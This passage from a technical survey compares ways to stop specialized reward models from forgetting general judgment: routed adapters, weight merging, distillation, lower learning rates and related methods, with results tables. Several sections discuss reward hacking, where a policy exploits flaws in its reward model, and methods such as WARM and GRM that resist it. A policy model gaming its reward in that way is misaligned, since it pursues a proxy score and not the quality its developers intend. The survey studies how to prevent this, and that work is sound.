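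Their results also give reason to doubt that routing is worthwhile. If a router always chose the matching specialist, the average distance over the five environments would be 0.287. The single model trained on all five had a slightly lower distance, 0.282. These models don't use adapters or compare chatbot answers, but the results show why a routed system should be compared with a jointly trained model.

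For a developer who already has a general reward model, a safer design is to use an adapter only when the router is confident and to leave all adapters off otherwise. General judgment then stays exactly as it was on every prompt that the router leaves alone. The remaining forgetting is

share of general prompts sent to an adapter × accuracy lost on those prompts

Suppose the law firm's router misclassifies 5% of general prompts as legal letters, and accuracy on those prompts falls from 80% to 50%. General accuracy then falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. Without a router, the same adapter could lower general accuracy by up to 30 points.

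The router should select an adapter using only the prompt, so that the same adapter scores both responses in a pair. Different adapters can score on different scales, which would make a comparison between their scores meaningless. The developer may also need to recalibrate each adapter's scores before training a policy on them.

Some prompts belong to more than one domain. If a hospital's lawyer asks for a letter to a patient about a medication error, the legal adapter favors formality and the clinical adapter favors brevity. Using only one adapter loses the other's preference, and turning both off loses both. The test set therefore needs such prompts, labeled by people who know both fields, and the developer should run it through the router instead of choosing the adapters by hand.

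## Merging or distilling separately trained specialists

Developers can train specialists separately and then combine them into a single model, instead of keeping them all and using a router to pick one for each prompt. They can average the specialists' weights, which takes no further training, or train a new model to reproduce the specialists' judgments, which is called distillation. Either way, each specialist learns its field without interference from the others, and any conflict between fields arises only when the developer combines them.

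### Averaging two models

The simplest merge combines a general reward model with its own specialized copy:

θ = λ × general + (1 − λ) × specialist

Here θ stands for all the weights, and λ is the general model's share. The developer can try many values of λ without retraining.

Suppose specialization raised both of the law firm's weights on formality, w and v, from 0 to 1.1. Merging with λ = 0.6 shrinks both to 0.44. Since w is now below 0.5, the general rankings recover. The model still ranks every pair of letters correctly, but with 71% confidence instead of 90%. L2-SP offers much the same trade-off but needs a new training run for each penalty strength.

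In practice, the performance lost to interpolation can be small at first but grow large as more is applied. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) reports results from merging language models specialized for customer-support tasks with their starting models. The scores below are averages over five models on public tests.

| λ | Trained task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
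| 0.7 | 49.7 | 29.6 |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score on the trained task by one point and recovered more than four points on the other tasks. Raising it again to 0.7 lowered the trained-task score by another 7.4 points and recovered only 2.1 points on the others.

Averaging works only if the two models use their weights in compatible ways. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by b and then by v outputs the input unchanged both when b = v = 1 and when b = v = −1. Averaging those two networks gives b = v = 0, which outputs zero for every input. Large networks have many equivalent versions, such as ones with the same hidden units in a different order, and unrelated training runs end up with different versions.

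Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually stay close enough for their weights to be averaged. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) checked this for reward models in *WARM*. When they interpolated between the weights of two models, the resulting model was at least as accurate as the same interpolation between the two models' accuracies. They note that this fails for networks trained from scratch, even with identical random starting weights. They also fitted the reward head before fine-tuning the rest of the network, since a random head can distort the features and make the models harder to average.

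### Averaging repeated runs

WARM (weight averaged reward models) addresses reward hacking, in which a policy exploits its reward model. Ramé and colleagues attribute the problem to the policy's responses drifting away from those in the preference data and to errors in some of the labels. They trained up to ten reward models on the same preferences about summaries, varying the data order, learning rate and starting checkpoint, then averaged the weights. A policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by a larger language model.

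When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble, which averages the models' scores instead of their weights. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a share p of the runs learns a feature, its strength is p in the ensemble but p² in the averaged model, because averaging the weights weakens both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it. A feature learned in one run out of four keeps a quarter of its strength in the ensemble and a sixteenth in the averaged model.

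A feature that only one of several runs on the same data learned is probably noise, but a feature that only one specialist learned may be the skill the developer wants to keep. WARM's success in merging such runs is therefore weak evidence for merging specialists. Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging reward models from successive rounds of RLHF. *UMM-RM* (2025) also uses averaging to counter reward hacking, but within one model. It trains several parallel versions of a layer, called experts, then averages them into a single layer.

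### Adding knowledge without preference pairs

A merge can also give a reward model knowledge from a model that never saw a preference pair. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a general reward model with language models fine-tuned on mathematics or code. All of them started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The merge averages the layers that the models have in common and keeps the general model's reward head. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent, with λ = 0.65. (Lin and colleagues define λ as the domain model's share, so they write 0.35.)

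| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH, also a math model | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 |

Merging with the two math models raised math accuracy by 11 and 17 points, while fine-tuning the reward model on a small set of math preference pairs raised it by 0.5 points. A three-way merge, with a weight of 0.2 each for MAmmoTH and the code model, reached 85.2% on math and 83.0% on code.

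Merging raised a Mistral reward model's accuracy on math comparisons from 55% to 85%, but this probably overstates the improvement, because the preferred answers are reference solutions and the rejected ones are GPT-4's mistakes, so a model can use style to help tell them apart. When the Mistral reward models picked the best of 16 solutions to school math problems, merging raised accuracy only from 44.2% to 46.6%. The Llama merges gained about five points on the same test. On a similar test with programming problems, the merged code model did no better than the general one.

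Each loss on Chat Hard and Safety is small enough on its own to be due to chance, but Lin and colleagues saw Safety fall with every model they merged, including the Mistral one. The Llama reward model also did worse than random guessing on both groups before the merge, so it had little good judgment to lose. Merging a reward model that starts at 90% on Safety would be a better test.

Lin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommend 0.5 to 0.8. Accuracy fell when the domain model had most of the weight, which is unsurprising because that model had never been trained with a reward head. On code, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank as the domain model's share grew, but accuracy was higher at λ = 0.65 than before the merge, so the gap was again a poor guide to accuracy.

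This method suits fields where good judgment depends on knowledge. A math model can help a reward model detect a wrong step in a proof. A medical language model would add medical facts, but not necessarily clinicians' preference for one-line answers.

Merging can also transfer preferences from text to images. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) merged a text reward model with a vision-language model derived from the same Llama model. On VL-RewardBench, which tests judgments of answers about images, the text reward model alone scored 38.9% and the vision-language model 42.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. A plain weighted average of the two models scored 51.0%, and the best merging method scored 59.7%. Without the images, that last model's score fell to 44.5%, so it was using them. But it still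 misjudged about 40% of pairs, which limits its usefulness, and the best merge settings differed between benchmarks.

Some developers avoid merging text and image reward models. *MSRL* (2026) describes training a reward model on text preferences, then on image captions, then on images. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding image preferences to the training data did not improve judgments of text, and recommends keeping two reward models and choosing between them by the type of input. That router is easy to build because it only has to check whether a prompt contains an image.

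### Combining several specialists

With more than two models, developers usually work with each specialist's change from the starting weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λ_k (θ_k − θ₀)

The difference θ_k − θ₀ is called a task vector. If each λ_k is 1 divided by the number of specialists, the merged model is the average of the specialists. If each λ_k is 1, the merge adds every change at full strength. TIES, a common refinement, keeps only the largest changes from each specialist. Where specialists change the same weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, averaging leaves a change of 0.05, while TIES keeps the 0.3.

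In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) compared these recipes on a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Like a reward model, it reads a text once and outputs scores. They trained five specialists and merged four, one each for renamed answer options, personnel requests, misleading instructions hidden in the text, and long documents. The table shows how much of the specialists' gains each method kept and how general accuracy changed relative to an ordinary fine-tuned model.

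| Method | Gains kept (%) | General accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 52 | +1.7 |
| All four changes at full strength | 42 | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64 | +1.5 |
| Joint training, first run | 120 | +0.3 |
| Joint training, second run | 116 | +0.9 |

Averaging gave each specialist a weight of one quarter but kept more than a quarter of each gain. Joint training on all the data still beat every merge. Replacing one specialist with a copy trained from a different random seed changed the share of the gains kept by up to 8 percentage points for the average and 23 for the full sum. Transferring only the output layers kept none of the gains, so the new skills were in the layers below.

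In two reinforcement learning studies, merging matched or beat joint training. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, trained separate 32-billion-parameter policies for general conversation, following exact instructions and calling software tools. Their merged policy scored 66.0 on a Russian tool-use test, compared with 60.9 for a policy trained on all three rewards at once. Joint training caught up only with a different starting point and 1.7 times the training budget. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the two approaches on a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps.

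The training method may explain the difference. Tsymboi and colleagues found that one model trained on pooled example answers was about as good as separate specialists, and that serious interference appeared only with reinforcement learning. Scalar reward models learn from fixed labeled pairs, so joint training is probably the strongest baseline for them, although Pan's small reward models did much better when trained separately. Judges trained by reinforcement learning have more to gain from separate training.

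Merging several models also makes the weights harder to choose. Tsymboi and colleagues merged their policies two at a time, and changing the order moved the score on their in-house conversation test from 65.1 to 69.0. Order can affect the weights themselves, since an even split at each step would give the last of three policies half the total weight and the other two a quarter each. *ACLArena* (2026) likewise reports that performance varies very unevenly with the weights. With a general model and three specialists, weights in steps of 0.05 allow 1,771 combinations. None requires training, but each has to be tested. The best result among so many will overstate how good that merge is, so the developer needs to confirm it on fresh pairs. The test pairs must cover general domains too.

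*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a merging method that averages changes to each weight only over the specialists that changed it. This reduces dilution because a change made by only one specialist keeps its full strength. The method depends on specialists changing different weights, which is more plausible for some training methods than others.

### Correcting a judge token by token

Distillation uses another round of training instead of a search for weights. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In off-policy distillation, a new student model learns to imitate text that the specialists generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and is trained on how the specialists would have continued it at each point. *RM-OPD* applies on-policy distillation to models that act as judges.

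The researchers first trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, each on about 25,000 preference pairs. They used reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict in the right format. The student then started from the same base model as its teachers. For each pair of responses, it wrote eight critiques with verdicts, and the teacher for that domain computed how likely it would have been to write each token. The signal for a token is

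log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student calls a step in a proof "valid", and it gave that word a probability of 0.6 while the math teacher gives it 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and training makes the word less likely. If the student writes "check", which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.6, the signal is +1.10, and the word becomes more likely. On average, this training reduces the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), on text that the student writes, and it doesn't use the preference labels. Reinforcement learning on verdicts gives a whole critique one reward, whether its reasoning was sound or the verdict was a lucky guess.

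Without reweighting, domains with long critiques would dominate this training. Mathematics produced 63.3% of the tokens, code 22.0% and safety 14.8%. The method therefore multiplies each domain's signal by its target share divided by its actual share of tokens. With equal targets, these overall shares would give weights of about 0.5 for mathematics, 1.5 for code and 2.3 for safety, though the method recomputes the weights for each small batch.

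The teachers also get written criteria that the student doesn't, such as advice to solve a math problem before comparing the answers. The student has to learn these criteria from the teachers' probabilities.

The researchers compared the student with a judge trained by reinforcement learning on all three domains together. The first two columns below show accuracy averaged over 16 sets of test pairs, for students built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The other columns show accuracy by domain on 12 of these sets for the DeepSeek version. All figures are percentages.

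| Judge | Qwen | DeepSeek | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.3 | 63.1 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Mixed-domain training | 71.5 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Three separate specialists | 77.4 | 75.1 | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| *RM-OPD* student | 75.4 | 76.1 | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| Student without reweighting | – | – | 86.1 | 70.4 | 76.1 |

The student beat mixed-domain training by 4.0 points with Qwen (5.55% in relative terms) and 3.3 points with DeepSeek (4.60%). With DeepSeek, it matched or beat the three specialists taken together, but with Qwen it stayed two points behind them. Without the reweighting, scores fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while mathematics changed by only 0.1.

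The written criteria raised the DeepSeek student's average over the 12 sets by 1.7 points, about half of its 3.3-point lead over mixed-domain training on the same sets. The mixed-domain judge did not have the criteria, so part of the lead comes from extra guidance. The criteria also lengthened the student's judgments from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens on average, which makes it slower to use.

The method requires four training runs, compared with one for mixed-domain training, and each new domain requires another specialist and another round of distillation. Teachers and student must share a tokenizer so that their token probabilities can be compared, and a commercial judge that returns only text can't serve as a teacher. The researchers tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

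A scalar reward model generates no tokens for a teacher to correct, but it could learn to match each specialist's preference probability on pairs from that specialist's field. The models would then not need to share a tokenizer or an architecture. However, the student would get one number per pair instead of thousands of token-level corrections.

### Fields without a specialist

This training does not directly protect a domain that has no teacher. When *RM-OPD* used only the math specialist, the DeepSeek student's safety accuracy fell from the base model's 59.9% to 56.1%. With math and code specialists it was 58.0%, and adding the safety specialist raised it to 78.6%.

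Results on conversation and writing were mixed. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, the student trained with all three specialists scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the base model and 58.1% for the mixed-domain judge. When picking the best of several responses, the student beat the mixed-domain judge by 5.3 points on creative writing and 6.8 on professional writing. But when comparing two pieces of creative writing, it scored 65.0%, below the mixed-domain judge's 67.7%.

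Distillation can make the student worse even in a domain that has its own specialist. On the safety pairs of RMB, another reward model benchmark, the Qwen base model scored 78.4% and its safety specialist 79.0%, but the student scored 73.9%. The set has more than 7,000 test examples, so the drop is not noise. The same student improved greatly on other safety tests, such as RewardBench 2, where the score rose from 69.8% to 84.0%. Someone who checked only that benchmark could have concluded that the student had become better at judging safety in general.

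Each critique also gets corrections from only one teacher, chosen by the dataset the prompt came from. For the hospital lawyer's letter about a medication error, the student would learn from either the legal judge or the clinical judge, but not both. The student also copies a teacher's confident mistakes.

A developer who starts with a good general judge could make it one of the teachers. The legal specialist would correct critiques of letters, and the frozen general judge would correct critiques of everything else. This amounts to anchoring on general prompts, using text the student writes itself. *RM-OPD* includes no general teacher, so how much general judgment adding one would preserve is untested.

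## Head-to-head comparisons and effects on the trained policy

Most experiments compare one remedy with ordinary training, and each uses its own models and data, so their results don't show which remedy works best. A few compare several remedies on the same test.

### Five remedies in one reward model experiment

The closest comparison on scalar reward models comes from Le and colleagues, who trained students of 8 billion parameters on a weaker teacher's labels. In addition to ANCHOR, their hidden-state penalty, they tried four simpler ways of limiting change:

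- keeping only 75% of the finished LoRA correction, which averages the student with its starting model
- stopping early, based on accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs
- using LoRA of rank 8 instead of 16
- penalizing changes to the weights with L2-SP

All students trained on HelpSteer3. The table shows how many points of accuracy each student gained over its teacher on HelpSteer3 (H3) and on two unfamiliar datasets, Anthropic Helpful (AH) and UltraFeedback (UF). The researchers did not run L2-SP on Qwen.

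| Remedy | Llama, H3 | Llama, AH | Llama, UF | Qwen, H3 | Qwen, AH | Qwen, UF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Weight averaging | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 | −6.23 | −4.00 | −0.12 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 | −3.84 | −3.17 | −0.58 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 | −3.73 | −3.72 | −3.29 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 | – | – | – |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 0.33 | −2.61 | 4.69 |

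With Llama, every remedy helped on both unfamiliar datasets. ANCHOR's four-point lead over L2-SP on Anthropic Helpful is almost three standard errors, while L2-SP's lead on UltraFeedback is less than one standard error. Part of ANCHOR's advantage depends on tuning. L2-SP with a penalty one-tenth as strong gained 6.16 and 7.58 points on the two datasets, and ANCHOR with a penalty ten times as strong gained 7.10 and 6.69. Both averaged 6.9 points.

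Weight averaging, early stopping and rank-8 LoRA each did worse than no remedy on all three datasets with Qwen. ANCHOR helped on two of them and hurt on Anthropic Helpful. Weight averaging also lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points on all three tests when Llama trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset.

This comparison probably understates how well weight averaging remedies forgetting. Keeping half of Llama's correction instead of 75% left the student at about 57% accuracy on HelpSteer3, 17 points below its teacher. Averaging moved the student toward its starting model, which had never learned to score responses. A developer specializing a general reward model would average toward a model that already judges responses well.

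All the students, including those with no remedy, used LoRA, so the experiment doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. It also leaves out replay and the language modeling loss, and it measures transfer rather than forgetting. The best evidence comparing how well more of the remedies prevent forgetting comes from experiments on language models.

### A smaller learning rate

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with five other methods on three language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 10,000 examples from MedCalc, which asks for calculations, such as risk scores, based on a patient's notes and supplies worked reasoning.

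Three of the methods are an L2 penalty on weight changes, LoRA and averaging with the starting weights. The other two reduce the influence of difficult training data. FLOW gives less weight to whole examples that the starting model finds hard. TALR, which Lin and colleagues introduced, works on single tokens and multiplies each token's loss by

p^(1/τ)

where p is the probability that the model currently gives the correct token, and τ controls how strongly the method favors easy tokens. With τ = 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1. As the model learns a difficult token, its weight rises.

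The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models. The general score combines tests of following exact instructions, school mathematics and programming. The low learning rate is 1e-6 and the high one is 5e-6.

| Method | MedCalc, low rate | General, low rate | MedCalc, high rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
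| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Lowering the learning rate in ordinary fine-tuning reduced the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but preserved 31 points of general ability. No remedy used at the high rate came close to that result. TALR had the best balance at the high rate, recovering 12 points of general ability while losing less than two points on MedCalc. Weight averaging retained the most general ability at both rates but lost much of the medical skill. Lin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods completely removes the trade-off.

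The LoRA results are weak evidence about LoRA itself. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so both rates tested were probably too low for it to learn the task. LoRA's general average is also low because of one model, Gemma, which scored 12.4% at both rates. The other two models averaged 67% and 66%.

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the benefit of small steps. If Δ is the improvement on the new task and λ is the step size, they show under certain assumptions that

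loss of general performance ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so even very small steps can't guarantee zero forgetting. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much lower.

### When small steps learn too little

A low learning rate worked on MedCalc partly because the models already gave high probability to most of the words in the training answers. It worked less well when Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about 200 invented authors (*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*). The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. The first column is accuracy on questions about these invented authors, in percent, and the other two are changes from the starting model, in percentage points.

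| Method | New facts | General tests | Spotting false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −9.8 |
| Lower learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | – |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | −1.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −4.3 |
| Weight averaging | 82.5 | −15.7 | −7.8 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −8.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | +5.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | +3.3 |

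The lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the model gained only 12 points on the new facts instead of 30. TALR had the same problem because it gives less weight to tokens such as unfamiliar names. Weight averaging did worse than using no remedy, perhaps because Prashant and colleagues chose every method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone.

The test in the last column is the closest of these to what a reward model does. The model is given a question with one true and one false answer and must identify the false one. Training on facts about imaginary authors lowered accuracy on this task by almost ten points, although that training involved no judging. The L2 penalty prevented most of that loss without reducing what the model learned.

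FINCH, the researchers' own method, changes the learning rate during training:

learning rate = base rate / √(current loss)

FINCH divides the learning rate by the square root of the current loss, so it takes small steps while the new material is unfamiliar and larger ones later, up to a fixed maximum. One step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most roughly the learning rate times the size of the gradient, which is itself at most a constant times the square root of the current loss. The division therefore keeps the limit on forgetting about the same at every step. Across three tasks and two models, ordinary fine-tuning lost 61.9 points in total and FINCH lost 3.9.

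FINCH needs only the training loss, so a developer could use it on a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss satisfies the same kind of limit, because the size of its gradient with respect to the reward difference is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the preferred response, and this is never greater than √(−log p). But FINCH has less room to help a reward model than a language model that is memorizing facts. A reward model's loss is 0.69 when it is guessing, and if training lowers this to 0.17, FINCH only doubles the learning rate. The language model's loss on those facts can fall by a much larger factor.

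### Which abilities fade

An average over general tests can hide large losses, as *VERA* showed for judges. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used 28 benchmarks to look for such losses in seven language models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained the models on legal or medical data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. Changes below are percentages of the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 is a 10% loss.

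Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage. In a comparison with matched training data, it caused an average loss of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for DPO. On a benchmark of legal tasks, DPO improved five of the seven models more than supervised fine-tuning did, so DPO's smaller loss wasn't simply the result of the models learning less.

In models trained on legal data, the losses from supervised fine-tuning varied widely between abilities and model families:

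- Performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4%, with the largest drop in the Llama models. DPO lowered it by about 9%.
- Llama's and Gemma's responses became more than 35% less wordy, while Qwen's shrank by 3.4%.
- Llama became 13.5% worse at following instructions and 16.6% worse at keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation. Its reasoning score fell by 8.2%, compared with 1.2% under DPO.
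- Factual knowledge and the use of long texts held up better, and larger models were not consistently safer than small ones.

Worryingly, DPO made Llama 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning restored some of the lost abilities, though a higher score doesn't prove that the original behavior came back.

Thede and colleagues also tested remedies on the medium-sized models. Merging with the starting model and lowering the LoRA rank both reduced forgetting but also lowered legal performance. Six merging recipes on Llama all showed this trade-off, as did a range of learning rates for LoRA.

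Replaying general data gave mixed results. It made up half of the supervised legal mix, and removing it helped some abilities and harmed others. Training on a general dataset alone didn't reliably reduce forgetting either. This fits the finding in *InstructReplay* that replaying answers from another source reduces forgetting less than replaying the model's own answers. Replaying pairs from the reward model's original training set would be a different test.

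### What carries over to reward models

The argument for small steps applies whatever a model outputs, so a developer should compare learning rates before adding a more complicated remedy. The low learning rate in Cheng and colleagues' four-style experiment may be one reason they saw so little forgetting on helpful and harmless pairs.

But the benefit may be smaller for scalar reward models. Lin and colleagues also trained language models to classify how well products match a shopper's search. When the training answers included reasoning, the lower learning rate was clearly better. When they contained only the label, a rate of five millionths did about as well as one millionth. The theory in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* predicts this, because the largest safe step shrinks as the number of difficult tokens in each example grows. A scalar reward model learns from one label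 per pair, which is much closer to the label-only case, while a judge trained to write out its reasons is closer to the case with reasoning.

FLOW and TALR are a poor fit for specialization. In a reward model, the hard examples are the pairs the model ranks wrongly, and these include every pair where clinicians disagree with general labelers. Suppose the general model gives the clinicians' choice a probability of 0.2. TALR's formula with τ = 1 would cut that pair's weight to 0.2, while a pair the model already ranks correctly with 90% confidence would keep a weight of 0.9. The method would protect general judgment by slowing the learning of preferences specific to the field.

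The size of the losses doesn't carry over either. As in *InstructReplay*, some of the losses come from shorter or badly formatted answers, which matter for judge models but not for scalar ones. For both kinds of model, the *CapTrack* results are a reason to include languages other than English in the general test set, especially if all the narrow preference pairs are in English.

DPO is the training method closest to reward-model training, since it also learns from preference pairs. Its small losses in general ability are encouraging, but its objective compares the policy with a frozen reference model, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not.

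### Does better judgment produce a better policy?

A small loss of accuracy can have a large effect when a policy produces many candidates. Suppose 1% of responses have a flaw that a reward model mistakenly scores above everything else. A random pair contains exactly one flawed response about 2% of the time, so the error lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But among 405 responses to the same prompt, there is a 98% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case the reward model will rank a flawed response first.

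Yang and colleagues tested GRM, their reward model with an added text loss, under this kind of pressure. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 20,000 preference pairs, then trained new reward models on those labels. The new models chose among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model scored the chosen responses.

With reward models of 7 billion parameters, the responses GRM chose reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those the ordinary reward model chose. The average with no selection was 0. Beyond roughly 150 responses per prompt, the gold scores of some ordinary models' choices leveled off or fell, even though the scores those models assigned kept rising. Averaging the scores of several reward models or taking the lowest one helped, but less than GRM did.

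The weakness appeared sooner with reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, gold scores began to fall early in training with the ordinary reward models. With GRM, the gold score rose along with GRM's own score. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, GRM still reached gold scores above 1.0, with no significant decline afterwards.

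The gold standard is a reward model built on the same Mistral model as the 7-billion-parameter reward models in the test, so a policy could exploit weaknesses the gold and tested models share without lowering its gold score. The scores also have no natural unit, so a threefold difference doesn't mean people would find the responses three times as good.

Le and colleagues ran a less demanding test, in which Llama reward models picked the best of four existing responses from UltraFeedback. Random guessing would pick the best response 25% of the time.

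| Trained on | Best of four, no remedy | Best of four, ANCHOR | Pairs, no remedy | Pairs, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2 | 48.9 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2 | 45.2 | 70.3 | 70.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6 | 55.5 | 76.4 | 77.4 |

Pairwise accuracy and selection of the best response improved together in all three cases. The gains in selection were larger, as expected, because the best response has to beat three others. But a test with four fixed responses is unlikely to expose a reward model's weaknesses, and no policy learned to exploit them.

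Malik and colleagues found in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy on their benchmark predicts the results of best-of-n selection better than it predicts those of reinforcement learning. Best-of-n resembles the benchmark because in both, a reward model picks the best response from a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, the responses change as the policy learns, and the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of the KL penalty, so the policy can move further from its starting point. Two specialized reward models with the same general accuracy could therefore train quite different policies.

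None of these experiments began with a general reward model and then specialized it, so they don't show how much forgetting harms a policy. A developer could measure this by training one policy with the general reward model and another with the specialized one, on the same general prompts. Human raters or an unrelated judge would then compare the two policies' responses. Before training, the developer should put both reward models' scores on the same scale, so that a difference in scale isn't mistaken for a difference in judgment.

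### What each remedy requires

The choice of remedy often depends on what a developer has available. Every remedy needs general test pairs to measure forgetting and choose settings, so the "General data" column lists only the data the remedy itself uses. "Extra memory" means memory used during training beyond what ordinary fine-tuning needs. A frozen copy doesn't always add much memory. Le and colleagues measured peak memory of about 38.7 gigabytes per processor both with and without ANCHOR. They used LoRA, where switching off the adapter can recover the starting network without storing it twice.

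| Remedy | General data | Frozen starting model | Extra memory | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | None | No | None | A run for each rate tried |
| Language modeling loss | None | Only for the version based on DPO | The language head and its outputs | A run for each weight tried |
| Replay of original pairs | Labeled pairs | No | Little | More steps per run |
| Replay of the model's own judgments | Prompts with responses | Only to label them beforehand | Little | More steps per run |
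| Anchoring outputs on general prompts | Unlabeled pairs | Yes | Up to one more model | More steps and a second forward pass |
| Anchoring hidden states on narrow pairs | None | Yes | Up to one more model | A second forward pass |
| L2-SP | None | Weights only | One more set of weights | A run for each strength tried |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Unlabeled pairs, used once | Weights only | Two more numbers per weight | One pass to estimate importance |
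| LoRA | None | Already part of the method | Less than full fine-tuning | A new search for the learning rate |
| Adapters with a router | Example prompts for the router | Shared by all adapters | Less than full fine-tuning | A run for each adapter and one for the router |
| Merging with the general model | None | Weights, after training | None | None |
| Merging several specialists | None | Shared starting weights | None | A run for each specialist |
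| Distilling several specialists | Prompts, if a general judge is one of the teachers | Only as a general teacher | The teachers, unless they score separately | A run for each specialist and one for the student |
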